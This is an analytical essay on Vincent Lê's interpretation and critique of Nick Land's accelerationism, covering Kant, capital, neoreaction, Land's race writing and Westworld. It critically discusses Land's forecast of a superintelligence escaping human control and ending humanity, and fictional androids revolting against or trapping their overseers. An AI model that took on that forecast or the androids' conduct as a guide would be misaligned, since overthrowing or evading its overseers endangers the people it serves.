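# Vincent Lê's reading and critique of Nick Land's accelerationist philosophy

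## Vincent Lê, Nick Land and the meanings of accelerationism

Vincent Lê is a Melbourne philosopher who has written since about 2017 on Nick Land, the British thinker whose work in the 1990s gave rise to accelerationism. Accelerationism, broadly, is the view that the forces transforming modern society should run faster and that trying to restrain them is a mistake. Self-described accelerationists disagree about nearly everything else, including whether any humans will survive the process. Land expects that none will and welcomes this. Lê reads all of Land's work as a single attack on the habit of seeing reality in human terms. In articles from 2017 and 2018, Lê rejected Land's further claim that capitalism carries out this attack. Lê defended Land at length against another critic in 2019, and has since moved closer to Land on capitalism, which Lê now regards as a necessary condition of any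 intelligence that pursues goals.

### Lê's work on Land

Lê earned a doctorate at Monash University with a thesis on Nietzsche's will to power. According to Lê's biography at The New Centre, a school of philosophy and theory, Lê has since taught at the University of Melbourne, Monash, Deakin and the Melbourne School of Continental Philosophy, and was a researcher at The Terraforming, a think tank at the Strelka Institute in Moscow. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, a long interview on Lê's Substack, Lê recalls becoming interested in Land in 2016 or 2017, while writing a thesis on Saint Augustine. Left-wing accelerationists, who hoped to use automation for egalitarian ends, were then asking what room Land's theory left for human agency. Lê looked for an answer in Calvin's doctrine of predestination, in which nobody can change the destination but a person may still choose how to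 feel about it.

Lê's first article on Land, published in 2017, discusses the television series *Westworld*, in which androids revolt against the owners of a theme park. It interprets the series through Land's philosophy, then uses the series to criticize that philosophy. *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science* (2018), published in *Cosmos and History* with the author's name spelled "Le", compares Land with Ray Brassier, a philosopher who knew Land at Warwick. Brassier looks to cosmology for proof that the world can do without us, while Land looks to capitalism. *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019), a review article in the same journal, sides with Land against Reza Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher who began under Land's influence and later moved away from it. Another essay, *Philosophy's Dark Heir*, discusses Land's horror stories.

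Lê's 258-page book, *Unknown Lands*, came last, published in 2025 by the small Melbourne publisher Index Press. It covers Land's work from his first readings of Schopenhauer, Nietzsche, Freud and Bataille to his later account of capitalism racing towards human extinction. *Land Down Under*, Hurst's (2026) report on the launch in a Brunswick church hall, dates most of the writing to 2017 and 2018, several years before newspapers and magazines took an interest in Land. About a hundred people came to the launch, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen ordered a copy. Lê is a founding editor of Index Press, so its decision to publish the book is not much evidence of outside approval. Hurst calls it the first book-length appraisal of Land, but that may be too generous. The blog The Dangerous Maybe has announced a "definitive edition" of its author's own book on Land, *Capital vs Subjectivity*,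 which suggests that an earlier edition already exists.

Lê reached a much larger audience in June 2026 with *The no-human future* (2026), an essay for the online magazine *Aeon*. Denyse O'Leary, a journalist who writes on faith and science, responded early in Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026), taking the essay as a warning about where denying human exceptionalism leads. This response uses the essay to support a separate argument more than it interprets Lê, who does not object to that denial. Academics often ask whether Lê favours what Land describes, and Lê tends to dismiss the question as irrelevant to critical philosophy in Kant's tradition.

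### Nick Land

Land, born in 1962, studied at the University of Essex, wrote a doctorate on Heidegger's reading of the poet Georg Trakl, and became a lecturer at Warwick. He published a book on Georges Bataille, *The Thirst for Annihilation*, in 1992. In 1995 he and Sadie Plant, a "cyberfeminist" philosopher, founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group that mixed philosophy with science fiction, electronic music and the occult. Its members and associates included the theorist Mark Fisher and the musician Kode9. Warwick soon disowned the group. In the late 1990s Land resigned, suffered a breakdown and disappeared from public view. He later resurfaced in Shanghai, where he wrote travel guides, among other things. His essays kept circulating, and in 2011 Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier collected them in *Fanged Noumena*, which had a first printing of 1,000 copies and, by Hurst's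 count, is now in its thirteenth edition. By then Land was moving towards neoreaction, the anti-democratic online movement associated with the software engineer Curtis Yarvin, and in 2012 he wrote a long manifesto for it, *The Dark Enlightenment*. Land and Yarvin appeared on stage together in San Francisco in February 2026, and one guest found their conversation "old fogey".

### Four terms

Land's argument starts from Immanuel Kant, who held that we know things only as they appear to us, in forms that our own minds supply. Kant called reality apart from these appearances the "thing in itself", or noumenon. In the 2018 article, Lê explains Land's objection that Kant can say nothing about things in themselves except that we can say nothing about them, which in practice reduces reality to what we make of it. Land finds a way past this limit in death. Because thinking stops at death, he takes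 it as the best evidence we have that reality exceeds what anyone can think.

Anthropocentrism is the habit of treating human concepts, needs and values as the measure of reality. For example, we need order and stability, so we suppose that the universe is fundamentally orderly and stable. Lê often calls this fault "anthropomorphism" and means nearly the same thing by it, as does Land. Land thought that avoiding its "vulgarity" was the only test of taste in philosophy. Antihumanism is the opposing view that human reason has no privileged place in reality or in the future of intelligence.

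Deterritorialisation, a term from *Anti-Oedipus* by the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, means the loosening of fixed social codes, roles and institutions. Capitalism does a great deal of this. A serf tied to one lord and one piece of land becomes a worker free to sell labour to anybody, and goods whose place was once settled by custom acquire a price. Deleuze and Guattari added that the old forms return in new shapes (reterritorialisation), since capitalism still relies on families and states. Land kept the idea of deterritorialisation but dropped this qualification. When Lê raises this in the interview, Land replies that Deleuze and Guattari have "absolutely zero authority" and that their reservations about capitalism are France's problem.

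The singularity is the supposed point at which machine intelligence improves itself beyond human understanding. The reasoning goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who argued that a machine good enough at designing machines would design a better one, which would do the same, and the gains would compound. Lê points out that these writers meant to warn people, while Land encourages us to give way. For Land, the singularity plays much the same role as death because both are limits beyond which human thought cannot go, although something is still thinking beyond the singularity.

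### The word and its three uses

The cultural theorist Benjamin Noys, not Land, coined the name "accelerationism". Noys introduced it in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010) as a critical label for a strain of French theory that wanted "to radicalise capitalism itself: the worse the better". Noys did not mention Land in that book, and made the connection only in *Malign Velocities* four years later. Land was content to adopt the name, and in 2017 wrote *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, which Land opens by predicting that readers will be too slow to deal with the subject coherently. Lê is less attached to the term. In conversation with Land, Lê says that it is not very useful for describing capital itself and fits politics better, because Lê now thinks politics can only speed capital up or slow it down.

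Most people who come across the word "accelerationism" today see it used in one of two senses other than Land's, and the *Aeon* essay is largely an attempt to distinguish his sense from those two.

In one sense, accelerationism is a strategy of white-supremacist terrorism. In August 2024 the Australian security agency ASIO raised its terrorism threat level from "possible" to "probable", and its director-general, Mike Burgess, named accelerationists among the reasons. He described them as people on the far right who want the present order to fall so that the one they consider rightful can return. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019 used the word in a section title of his manifesto. He argued there for making society unstable and uncomfortable wherever possible, because he believed that gradual change never wins and that only a crisis will bring people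 to act. Lê observes that the strategy is older than the name, since an American group called the Order tried to start a race war in the 1980s.

The other is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which two pseudonymous Twitter users, "Beff Jezos" and "Bayeslord", launched in 2022. Its adherents hold that unrestricted technological and market competition is the best way to solve any problem, whether poverty, war or climate change. Andreessen, its most prominent sympathiser, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that there is no problem, natural or technological, "that cannot be solved with more technology". Lê connects the movement with the support that part of Silicon Valley gave Donald Trump in 2024. He also connects it with the Stargate Project, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to 500 billion dollars in AI by 2029, which Trump announced on taking office.

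Land's own philosophy is the third and oldest of these, and it offers neither a restored nation nor a richer humanity. On Lê's account, Land aimed throughout to break the human-centred picture of the world. In 1988 he still expected a revolt against capitalism to do this, but by 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do it more thoroughly. In a passage that Mind Matters reproduces, Lê says that Land is committed to "an absolute – if inhuman – knowing of the real", and that all human beings can contribute is to get out of the way. O'Leary sums up the doctrine as a belief that the machines that replace us will be better than we are, but in Lê's description any improvement lies in what can be known.

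Lê does find that Land and the terrorists share a belief that pushing the modern world to breaking point will produce a sudden change of state. But the terrorists then, in Lê's words, "take a step backwards" and hope for the revival of old traditions, while Land in the 1990s had no interest in tradition or in the survival of any human population, white or otherwise. This is a convincing account of the 1990s texts, because a philosopher who looks forward to the extinction of the species cannot consistently want to save one part of it.

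The later Land is harder to separate clearly from racial politics. In 2018 Lê argued that Land does not assert in *The Dark Enlightenment* that races are unequal, only that liberals treat their equality as a dogma they will not allow anyone to test. Yet Hurst quotes a line from the same text saying that calling belief in "substantial human equality" a superstition is an insult to superstition, which is surely a criticism of the belief itself as well as of how people hold it. Hurst also describes Land's current posts on X as full of crime statistics about race and immigration, along with antisemitic theories. Lê's contrast therefore works for Land's writing from one decade but would need more argument to cover his whole career, though none of this makes Land a source for the Christchurch manifesto.

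### Andreessen's machine and Land's

The comparison with e/acc is closer, because Land and Andreessen both treat capitalism and technology as one self-reinforcing process and want governments to leave it alone. Andreessen writes that this "techno-capital machine" may be "the most pro-human thing there is" and that it "serves us". Land reverses this relationship in his essay "Machinic Desire". He describes what looks to us like the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself "entirely from its enemy's resources", with humans as both the enemy and the resources.

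The science fiction rests on an economic argument, which Lê states more soberly in the interview. Competing firms have to invest most of their profits in better means of production, because a firm that consumes its profits falls behind. Better machinery yields higher profits, which go into still better machinery. Improving production, at first a means of satisfying people's wants, thus becomes an end in itself, and those wants matter only so far as they keep it going. If this is correct, the machine may serve us now, but we can't infer from that what it will do once it can manage without us.

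A defender of e/acc can reply that however much a firm reinvests, it must eventually sell something, and so far the buyers have been human beings whose lives the goods have mostly improved. Land therefore needs a further premise, that an artificial superintelligence will arrive which has no use for human customers or workers and will not be under human control. The two positions divide over this premise, and a closer reading of Land cannot settle it because it depends on what such machines would be like and who would direct them.

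Lê's charge, however, is mainly that others have misread Land. He opens the essay by saying that the terrorists and the technologists "both have it wrong", and later complains that many of the newer accelerationisms have "profoundly misunderstood Land's initial vision". This may count for little against e/acc. A movement can adopt a word without owing anything to the person it came from, and this word came from Noys, who used it as a criticism. Nor did e/acc begin as an interpretation of Land. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes the May 2022 announcement, in which Beff Jezos presented the idea as a product of the eccentric fringe of technology Twitter. Samo Burja, a political scientist, replied with a sigh that "accelerationism" had become a mere buzzword.

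The charge has more force against Andreessen personally. Sobchak reports in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* that Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint", which raises the question of whether Land would agree with him. On the main point Land would not, since he would firmly deny being an optimist of any kind, as D'Ancona remarks in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. So Lê is right that a reader who came to Land through the manifesto would be badly misled about what Land thinks. But a list of patron saints is a declaration of admiration, and Andreessen could remove Land's name from it without changing any of his arguments.

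Land requires less agreement with his own philosophy than Lê does before calling someone an accelerationist. In the interview, he discusses some American communists who want to speed capitalism up because they expect it to abolish human labour and leave everyone with free time. Land has theoretical objections and thinks they are probably wrong about where the process leads, but says that if their recommendations are accelerationist, "then I'm your brother". He regards people who want to slow things down as his opponents. By that standard Andreessen is an accelerationist, whatever his manifesto promises about human welfare. The Christchurch murderer is not, because he hoped to bring the modern world down and go back. Land's test would therefore separate two movements that Lê's essay groups together as misunderstandings of Land.

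A reason to expect that unrestricted competition will stop benefiting people would count against e/acc. Lê's essay provides the basis for one by contrasting Andreessen's confidence with Land's forecast, and it is fair to ask Andreessen why a process that nobody is allowed to steer should keep serving anybody in particular. But Land's forecast can refute e/acc only if it is sound, and Lê's own view of capitalism has shifted. In the articles of 2017 and 2018, Lê argues that Land was wrong about capitalism. In the interview, Lê sides with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who saw the market as a system that organises itself without anyone planning it. Lê also maintains that nobody can leave the course that capitalism sets. This position is much closer to Land's, but it is an argument about what goal-directed intelligence requires, and it does not imply human extinction.

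## Lê's case that Land makes one argument throughout

Lê thinks Land has kept the same goal throughout his work and changed his mind only about how to reach it. In a 1988 essay, Land called for a violent feminist revolution against capitalism. A few years later he was praising capitalism for tearing society apart. By 2012 he was recommending company-run states, and soon after that he was writing horror stories. In the outline of a course taught in Melbourne in 2019, Lê presents each of these shifts as a new attempt to break the habit of seeing reality in human terms by confronting us with our own death.

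Lê's reading starts from Kant, whom Land treats as the model case of reducing reality to what it is for us. The argument for this reduction is that anyone who claims to think about a thing as it is apart from thought is still thinking about it. Land objects that Kant has in this way settled in advance how anything outside us may appear.

Land derives a rule for judging philosophies from death, which he treats as the limit of thought. Lê explains the rule in the 2018 article: a philosopher's claim to know reality is good only so far as the philosopher admits that thought will end. Land applies it to phenomenology, the tradition that describes the world as it appears in experience, and he counts Hegel, Heidegger and Derrida as part of that tradition. He accuses the whole tradition of trying to prove that death is impossible, in a passage that Lê quotes in *Philosophy's Dark Heir*. If the world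 fitted our concepts completely, it would leave no room for our deaths.

Philosophy should therefore seek out whatever confronts us with our end, and the only thing that changes over time is Land's view of what does this best. In his writings from 1988 to 1992, the Land whom Lê calls "young" thinks it is revolt against capitalism. From 1993 on, the "mature" Land thinks it is capitalism itself and the artificial superintelligence he expects it to produce.

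### What death can show

The rule for judging philosophies is the strongest part of this argument. If someone holds that reality is only what minds make of it, it is fair to ask what existed before minds and what will remain after them. But the end of thinking does not show that the thinking was mistaken. A Kantian can accept that everyone will die and treat this as one more fact about the world as it appears to us. Death may show that reality will outlast our thinking, but it does not show that reality is chaotic and destructive, as Land believes on Lê's account.

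The next step, from the significance of death to the pursuit of it, is weaker. Lê describes this pursuit in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the course outline, Land wants to confront humanity with its mortality, which requires living people who can reflect on it. In the 2018 article, a philosopher who truly loves wisdom "must pursue our own death" so that reality can disclose itself, but extinction would leave nobody to whom reality could disclose anything.

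Brassier's work shows that one can take the eventual death of the sun as a reason to stop treating the universe as though it existed for our sake, without asking anyone to hasten the end. Lê quotes Mark Fisher's summary of this position, in which extinction becomes a challenge for thought because nobody can experience it. Brassier also asks how Land can describe the workings of reality if, as Land says, thought always misrepresents them. Lê reports this objection but does not answer it on Land's behalf.

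Land also needs the value judgement that contact with reality matters more than the survival of anyone who might have it. The superintelligent machine of his later work makes this easier to accept, since it could go on thinking after we are gone. But Land says that its thinking is inconceivable to us, and if he is right, we cannot know whether it would see reality as it is or with distortions of its own. Our mortality is therefore a reason for modesty in philosophy, but it is not enough to justify welcoming extinction, as Land does.

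### Revolt against capitalism

"Kant, Capital and the Prohibition of Incest", which appeared in the winter of 1988–89, is Lê's main example of the young Land. Land begins with apartheid, under which the South African government assigned black people to nominally separate "homelands" so that employers could use their labour while the state denied them a say in politics. Land argues that rich countries treat the Third World in the same way, with national borders taking the place of the homelands.

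Land then finds this pattern in Kant. Kant wanted to know how we can have "synthetic a priori" knowledge, which tells us something new yet holds in advance of experience. He answered that the mind supplies the forms that anything must take to appear to us, while the material comes from outside. To Land, this resembles the way a trading empire depends on foreigners for its growth but admits them only on terms fixed beforehand. He compares Kant's forms to exchange value, since a thing must have a price before it can enter a market. He calls this arrangement "inhibited synthesis", a mixing with outsiders that stops short of changing the insiders. He looks to women to end it, because descent through the male line has left them with no ancestry of their own to defend and so with little stake in nation or race. He insists that the struggle will be military.

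Lê's reading fits much of this. Land already attacks Kant and wants to let in what Kant keeps out. But death hardly figures as a tool of critique, and what Kant keeps out is largely people: migrants, colonised workers and women. Land objects to the Kantian order here because it exploits human beings, whereas a few years later the "outside" is a machine intelligence that will do away with them. Lê can describe both positions as attacks on anthropocentrism, but only in terms so general that they hide a change in what Land cared about.

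The end of the essay is better evidence of continuity than anything Land says about death. He tells feminists not to let nostalgia for something older lead them to criticise the forces that capitalism and patriarchy have set loose, such as trade, migration and the mixing of peoples. They should push these forces further than the existing order can absorb. Land already wanted to go further and faster in 1988, when he believed that capitalism was holding these forces back. He later came to believe that capitalism was releasing them, which is a smaller change than a move from revolution to the free market would suggest.

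In their introduction to Land's *Fanged Noumena*, Mackay and Brassier also find a "startling consistency" in the collected texts, although they locate it in a search for contact with the unknown. They knew the material well as its editors, so their view is useful support for Lê's case. They are franker than Lê about what was lost when Land's position changed. In 1988 Land dismissed the idea of handing all social decisions to the market as an impossible fantasy, and they remark that he later seems to venerate it.

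### The turn to capital

Lê traces the change to Land's use of Deleuze and Guattari. In *Anti-Oedipus*, they describe the "body without organs", a condition in which a person or a society has no fixed functions left. Capitalism tends towards this condition but never reaches it, because it keeps reterritorialising. They associate reaching it with social collapse, madness and death.

According to Lê, Land makes two changes to this theory. Deleuze and Guattari regard the annihilation at the end of the process as a danger, but Land welcomes it because he has already decided that reality can be reached only through the end of human thought. He also drops their caveat about reterritorialisation. He needs both changes. If capitalism always rebuilds what it destroys, it will never bring human thought to an end, and if annihilation is still a danger, capitalism's movement towards it is a reason to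 resist.

In "Making it with Death", published in January 1993, Land makes only part of this move. He urges readers to look for the places where capital is "most inhumane, unsentimental, and out of control", and describes capitalism as a machine for social suicide. But near the start he still includes the caveat he later drops, agreeing with Deleuze and Guattari that capitalism's liberating tendency is opposed by a revival of older controls, including religion, the state and marriage.

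The essay also contains a sentence that Lê relies on in both articles, in which Land calls death "the impersonal subject of critique". Land is explaining there how Deleuze differs from socialists who complain that capitalism turns workers into zombies and want to bring them back to life. These socialists condemn capitalism for its deadness, whereas Land wants the deadness itself to carry out the critique. "Death" in this passage means a state of zero intensity, from which new arrangements can form, more than the end of anyone's thinking. Lê has therefore stretched the sentence, which is not aimed at Kant, to cover Land's whole method. This is defensible, since Land wrote in his book on Bataille that matter and death are in some sense identical, but the link between mortality and the critique of Kant is partly Lê's own.

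In "Circuitries", Land says that the future of thought lies in "a becoming inhuman of cognition", and that only superstition could lead us to expect centuries more of human dominance. Lê teaches it as a mature text, but the list of sources in *Fanged Noumena* dates it to 1992, among the young Land's writings and before "Making it with Death". Journals do not always publish essays in the order they were written, so this proves little about when Land changed his mind. It does mean that Lê's boundary at 1993 is only approximate. That does not weaken the case that Land makes one argument throughout, and may even help it, because it makes a sudden conversion less likely.

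The passage Lê quotes from "Machinic Desire", published later in 1993, does not include this caveat. In it, Land describes how the desire of machines tears up political cultures, deletes traditions and heads towards "zero control". In "Meltdown", a 1994 talk, he concludes that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". By then, on Lê's reading, the superintelligent machine has taken over death's role in Land's argument.

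This explains why Land could change sides without giving up his aim, but not why he changed when he did. A constant aim cannot by itself account for a new choice of means, so he must also have come to believe something new about capitalism. Lê points to Deleuze and Guattari and to the forecasts of Good and Vinge, but Land had to alter Deleuze and Guattari's ideas and reverse the moral of the forecasts before either would support him.

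### Democracy, company-run states and horror

In *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012), Land argues that democracy gives elected politicians an incentive to spend public money now, because they hold power for only a few years and anything left in the treasury may go to the other party. Following the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, he contrasts them with a king, who also exploits his subjects but has a reason to preserve the country's value because he regards it as his property. Land concludes that democracy destroys the habit of giving up something today for the sake of the future, and that civilisation consists largely of this habit.

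The remedy Land discusses is Yarvin's "neocameralism", in which a company would own the country, its shareholders would elect a board, and the board would appoint a chief executive. Residents would be customers, with no vote but with the right to leave. Lê explains the appeal in terms of anthropocentrism. Politicians who need votes must satisfy people's immediate wants, which uses up resources that could have gone into technology, whereas a company that owned the state could invest for decades. On this view, Land's alliance with neoreaction is tactical.

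Lê has some basis for this, since Land does complain that long-range technical and economic improvement is in no democratic politician's interest. But the company-run state is supposed to succeed by pleasing its residents, and Land wants it to be clean, secure and attractive enough to draw customers. Later in the essay he praises East Asian cities where women can walk alone at night, and says that a society without this kind of safety is not civilised. He is judging civilisation by a thoroughly human standard. Hurst also finds a more familiar programme in the text, with a constitutional republic, a much smaller government and hard money in place of central banking, all of which a libertarian with no interest in superintelligence could endorse.

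Land's horror fiction fits Lê's reading much better. A philosopher who says that reality exceeds our concepts has to use concepts to say so, while a storyteller can present something without explaining it. Lê argues in *Philosophy's Dark Heir* that this is why Land turned to what Land calls "abstract horror", in which we never see the monster as it is. One of Land's examples is the creature in John Carpenter's film *The Thing*, which is visible only in the distorted bodies of its prey.

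Lê connects the cyclone in Land's novella *Chasm* (2015) with a chapter of Land's 1992 book on Bataille. Kant had compared human understanding to an island in a stormy ocean full of illusions, and in that chapter Land took the side of the ocean and the cyclone. In *Chasm*, five men on an automated ship are carrying a sealed container to the deepest part of the ocean when they pass through a cyclone, which the narrator calls "the Thing". The image serves the same purpose in both books, published 23 years apart, which is direct evidence that Land's project is continuous.

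Land's other novella, *Phyl-Undhu* (2014), raises a difficulty. A couple enter their daughter's computer game and meet the "Great Filter", a supposed obstacle that destroys advanced civilisations and so explains why we have never found any. In an essay from the same year, Land says that any true artificial intelligence would first experience horror at this Filter. Lê quotes the line in arguing that artificial intelligence will itself carry out the extermination. But a machine horrified by the Filter is presumably also in danger from it. Much like us, it would face a limit that it cannot think past, which makes it a less convincing candidate for the mind that finally escapes such limits.

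### Equality and race

Almost anything, including feminist war, stock markets and sea monsters, can fit a goal as general as unsettling the human point of view. Lê's reading should therefore be tested against a case where it could fail, such as Land's writing on race. In 2018, Lê defended *The Dark Enlightenment* by saying that Land does not argue there "that people and races are in fact unequal" but only objects to treating equality as a dogma.

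This is an accurate summary of a passage in the second part of *The Dark Enlightenment*, where Land says that even if progressive beliefs about human nature are true, nobody holds them for that reason. As a statement about people, though, Lê's sentence is wrong. In a later part, Land says that "people are not equal" and that "nothing can make them equal". He lists ethnicity among the ways human inequality shows itself, and describes intelligence, as measured by IQ, as the most troublesome difference because it is so closely related to how people fare in modern societies.

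It is harder to judge as a statement about races. Many of the differences Land lists are between individuals, and he remarks that anyone with two children knows they were not born the same. We cannot infer differences between group averages from variation among individuals. However, Land is replying to a writer at the website *Jezebel*, who had argued that if people are born equal, large racial inequalities must result from racism. To rebut that argument, he needs groups to differ as well as siblings, whether by birth or by upbringing. When he discusses the orderliness of East Asian populations, he leaves open whether heredity is part of the cause. He does not assert that some races are innately inferior, but his argument gives that possibility far more support than Lê allows.

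Lê also points out that Land ridicules white nationalists and ends by dismissing the whole racial quarrel as trivial beside the new species to come. This is good evidence that Land did not want to preserve the white race, but he could still have believed that races are unequal and that the difference would soon cease to matter. In a later blog post, "Hyper-Racism" (2014), Land predicted that successful and intelligent people would increasingly marry one another, and that their descendants might in time become a separate species. Land shows no loyalty to existing races there, but his prediction is based on inherited inequality.

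Land has not moved on, and the posts on X that Hurst describes in May 2026 are hard to derive from any critique of anthropocentrism. Someone who circulates figures on crimes by immigrants presumably cares about the safety of existing residents and about who lives among them. In 1988, Land had called immigration controls and nationality laws proto-fascist. Lê can explain Land's change of attitude to capitalism between these dates as a new means to an old end, but it is hard to see what end of Land's the posts on immigration could serve, unless he wants fewer immigrants.

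Lê could reply that the posts are not philosophy. Hurst reports that *Unknown Lands* treats Land as a "sociocultural symptom" rather than a mere person, and that Land regards the biographical perspective as a delusion. This is a reasonable way to read the essays of the 1990s, but in 2018 Lê said that Land never wavers from his key idea, from the earliest essays to the latest blog posts. The claim is plausible for the attack on Kant, the theory of capital and the horror fiction. To extend it to everything Land has written, Lê would have to treat the racial politics as either tactical or irrelevant, and Land has written too much about it over too many years for either reading to be convincing. Fisher had already noticed a second strand by 2010. He called Land "our Nietzsche", with the same "bizarre mixture of the reactionary and the futuristic", in a remark that opens the foreword to *Okkultes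 Denken*, a German collection of Land's writings.

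## Lê's objections to Land on capital and machine intelligence

Land's philosophy depends on capitalism producing a mind free of human illusions and then eliminating humanity. In the 2017 and 2018 articles, Lê doubts that it can do this. He argues that capitalism, and perhaps the machines as well, will turn out to be more human than Land supposes. These objections do not assume that human extinction would be bad.

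### Dolores and Maeve

*Westworld* takes place in a theme park where rich guests do as they like with androids called hosts, which repeat the same storylines and lose their memories after each one. In the first season, as an essay in boundary 2 recounts, the hosts become sentient and revolt violently against the people who made and controlled them. Lê uses the two main villains to illustrate Land's philosophy. Ford, who helped create the hosts, and the Man in Black, who has spent 30 years killing them for sport, both incite the hosts to overthrow humanity and begin the next stage of evolution. Lê then uses two of the hosts, a rancher's daughter named Dolores and a brothel madam named Maeve, to argue against Land. The article's abstract attributes three objections to both characters jointly, so matching each objection to particular scenes requires some inference.

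Lê objects to Land's belief that AI will be free of human-like "dissimulations". In the 2018 article, Lê uses this word for a kind of self-deception in which people hide reality from themselves behind flattering ideas of their own importance. In *Westworld*, Dolores becomes conscious through something like it. As Xenogothic explains in *The New West of Westworld* (2018), the hosts have to journey inwards, as if through a maze, until they mistake their programming for a voice of their own, and only Dolores reaches the centre. There she gains a human kind of consciousness. Maeve, another host, plans an escape and refuses to believe it when she is shown by a fellow host that somebody wrote the plan into her code.

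Lê also disputes the claim that capitalism speeds up technology. In the series it seems to hold technology back, since a business that sells obedient androids has little reason to let them think. Before the park opened, Ford's partner Arnold believed that Dolores was becoming conscious and wanted to cancel the opening. Ford went ahead, and Dolores spent about the next three decades entertaining customers. The company also keeps Maeve's intelligence below what her design allows, and she has to bully two technicians into raising it.

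Lastly, Lê rejects Land's picture of reality as pure destruction, which leaves no room for the desire for stability and self-preservation. Maeve boards the train to freedom, then gets off to look for her daughter, although she knows that programmers invented the relationship. Dolores does kill, but on behalf of hosts who want to go on living.

### What a television series can show

Land assumes that a machine intelligence will be alien to us, and a story that makes sense without this premise shows that he needs to argue for it. He can't easily dismiss fiction as evidence, since he relied on so much of it himself. In *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, a Lithuanian article on Land's theory of capital, Tuomas (2022) notes how much Land's 1990s essays owe to William Gibson's novels and *Terminator 2*.

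But films can illustrate either side. Tuomas cites *Ex Machina* (2014), in which an android outwits the people testing her and leaves them locked in, as a sign that Land's ideas still suit popular culture. Scriptwriters give androids human attachments because audiences have to care about the characters. If machine intelligence is inconceivable, as Land says, it could not be a television character. Lê's objections therefore need other support, and some have more than others.

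The objection about self-deception has considerable merit. Developers train today's language models on human writing, and the models have picked up human errors along with human knowledge. Land could reply that later systems will outgrow these errors. Perhaps they will, but even a superintelligence might acquire illusions of its own, because any mind smaller than the universe has to simplify it, and the simplifications that help a mind reach its goals need not be true.

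A drama is not evidence about whether capitalism speeds up technology, which is a question for economic history. A company may well withhold an invention that threatens its profits, but a rival without those profits to protect has a reason to sell it. In AI, competition between private companies has recently coincided with very fast progress. Capitalism is not solely responsible, since governments paid for much of the early research on computing and the internet, but the example still favours Land's view over Lê's.

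Land's timetable is easier to criticize. "Meltdown" lists dates that come closer and closer together, from 1500 and 1756 to 2010 and 2011, and Tuomas remarks that Land was obviously wrong. Land was also disappointed by what the internet became. He told an interviewer in 2018 that for anyone who had started from Deleuze and Guattari, the dominance of Facebook was comically horrible. The anonymous cyberspace of the 1990s had given way to a place where people post under their own names. Tuomas also wrote that the idea of the singularity had become less popular in this century, but that decline did not continue over the next few years.

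Lê's objection about destruction is philosophically the strongest of the three. Living things that keep themselves going are as much a part of reality as whatever eventually destroys them, so a theory that counts only the destruction as real is incomplete. Land's own account of capital also requires some stability. In a passage that Lê quotes in 2019, Land says that capital owes its "scandalous immortality" to its "inventiveness in ways to kill itself". Capital survives when companies fail and machines become obsolete, but only while courts enforce contracts and power stations keep running.

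### Brassier on knowledge

The 2018 article reports two charges that Brassier made against Land, mainly in a talk at Goldsmiths in London in 2010. One is about knowledge. Land treats every picture that thought forms of the world as a distortion produced by material processes, so Brassier asks how Land can tell us anything about those processes. Deleuze could reply that we have some intuition of what matter is like, but Land has cut thought off from reality too completely to say this. According to Brassier, Land instead stops asking whether a theory is true and asks whether a practice intensifies these processes, which turns into a politics of speeding up capitalism.

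Lê quotes a passage that could serve as Land's defence, in which Land writes that materialism is "not a doctrine, but an expedition" and offers no propositions for anyone to judge. If Land meant only that reality exceeds our ideas of it, he would not need to describe it. But he also says that reality is destructive, that capital embodies it and that AI will complete the destruction, and these are all propositions. Treating materialism as a practice doesn't help him either, because anyone who sets out to intensify a process needs true beliefs about what would intensify it.

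Brassier's own solution is science. He borrows a distinction from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars between the "manifest image", in which people act on intentions and reasons, and the "scientific image" of particles, fields and neural processes. Scientists keep correcting both the manifest image and their own theories, as when Einstein's theory of relativity showed the limits of Newton's physics. They can therefore show that our ideas differ from reality without claiming to have closed the gap. Land, by contrast, complained that physics is "forever pompously asserting that it is on the verge of completion". Brassier's position is stronger because he can explain how we find out that we were wrong.

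### Greed and the market

Brassier's other charge is that capitalism is too human for Land's purposes. He said in a 2009 interview that capitalism, however impersonal it looks, cannot do without traders, managers, workers and shoppers and their "banal personal and psychological traits". Anyone who promotes capitalism is therefore serving these people's wants. Brassier also holds that a practice cannot be separated from the identifiable ends it serves, so Land cannot say that he is merely using the capitalists for his own ends. Lê has "no qualms" about this critique and describes Land's later politics as gratifying people's "basest passions and greed", but he adds that a sufficient critique would need more elaboration.

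A process can depend on people without any of them controlling it. In a bank run, depositors withdraw their money because they fear losing it, and together they bring down the bank and lose their savings. Capitalism could likewise depend on greed and still ruin the greedy, which is roughly what Land predicts. Greed also differs from anthropocentrism, since a trader can want a larger bonus without believing that the universe exists for our sake.

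Lê's later view of the market undercuts Brassier's charge. In the interview with Land, Lê contrasts Hayek with another Austrian economist, Ludwig von Mises, who rejected the idea that the market is an autonomous machine and traced everything in it to individuals' conscious decisions. Lê is "team Hayek for sure", whereas Brassier's argument depends on something like Mises's view.

The part of the charge that holds up is that people have some power over capitalism if it needs them. Tuomas argues that capital cannot circulate without human labour, and that workers show this whenever they strike. Land hides the conflict by treating labour as one more part of the market's self-regulation. Even J. Ellis, a loyal follower of Land who published a book on him in 2020, does not accept that the human subject disappears.

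How long this power lasts depends on automation. Software already places many of the stock exchange orders that human dealers used to place. An essay in e-flux on the book *Exocapitalism* goes further, describing capital as "increasingly indifferent to the problems of reproducing organic life". Software suits capital better than physical goods, which require labour, carry fixed costs and are harder to produce in larger quantities. Yet the essay's main example is Salesforce, whose product helps other businesses manage their customers. Shoppers and owners are harder to replace than dealers. One machine can order parts from another, but the profits still go to companies that people ultimately own. Brassier is right about capitalism so far. To refute Land's forecast, he would also have to show that automation will stop before it replaces the remaining people, which the argument Lê reports does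 not do.

### A politics to free science

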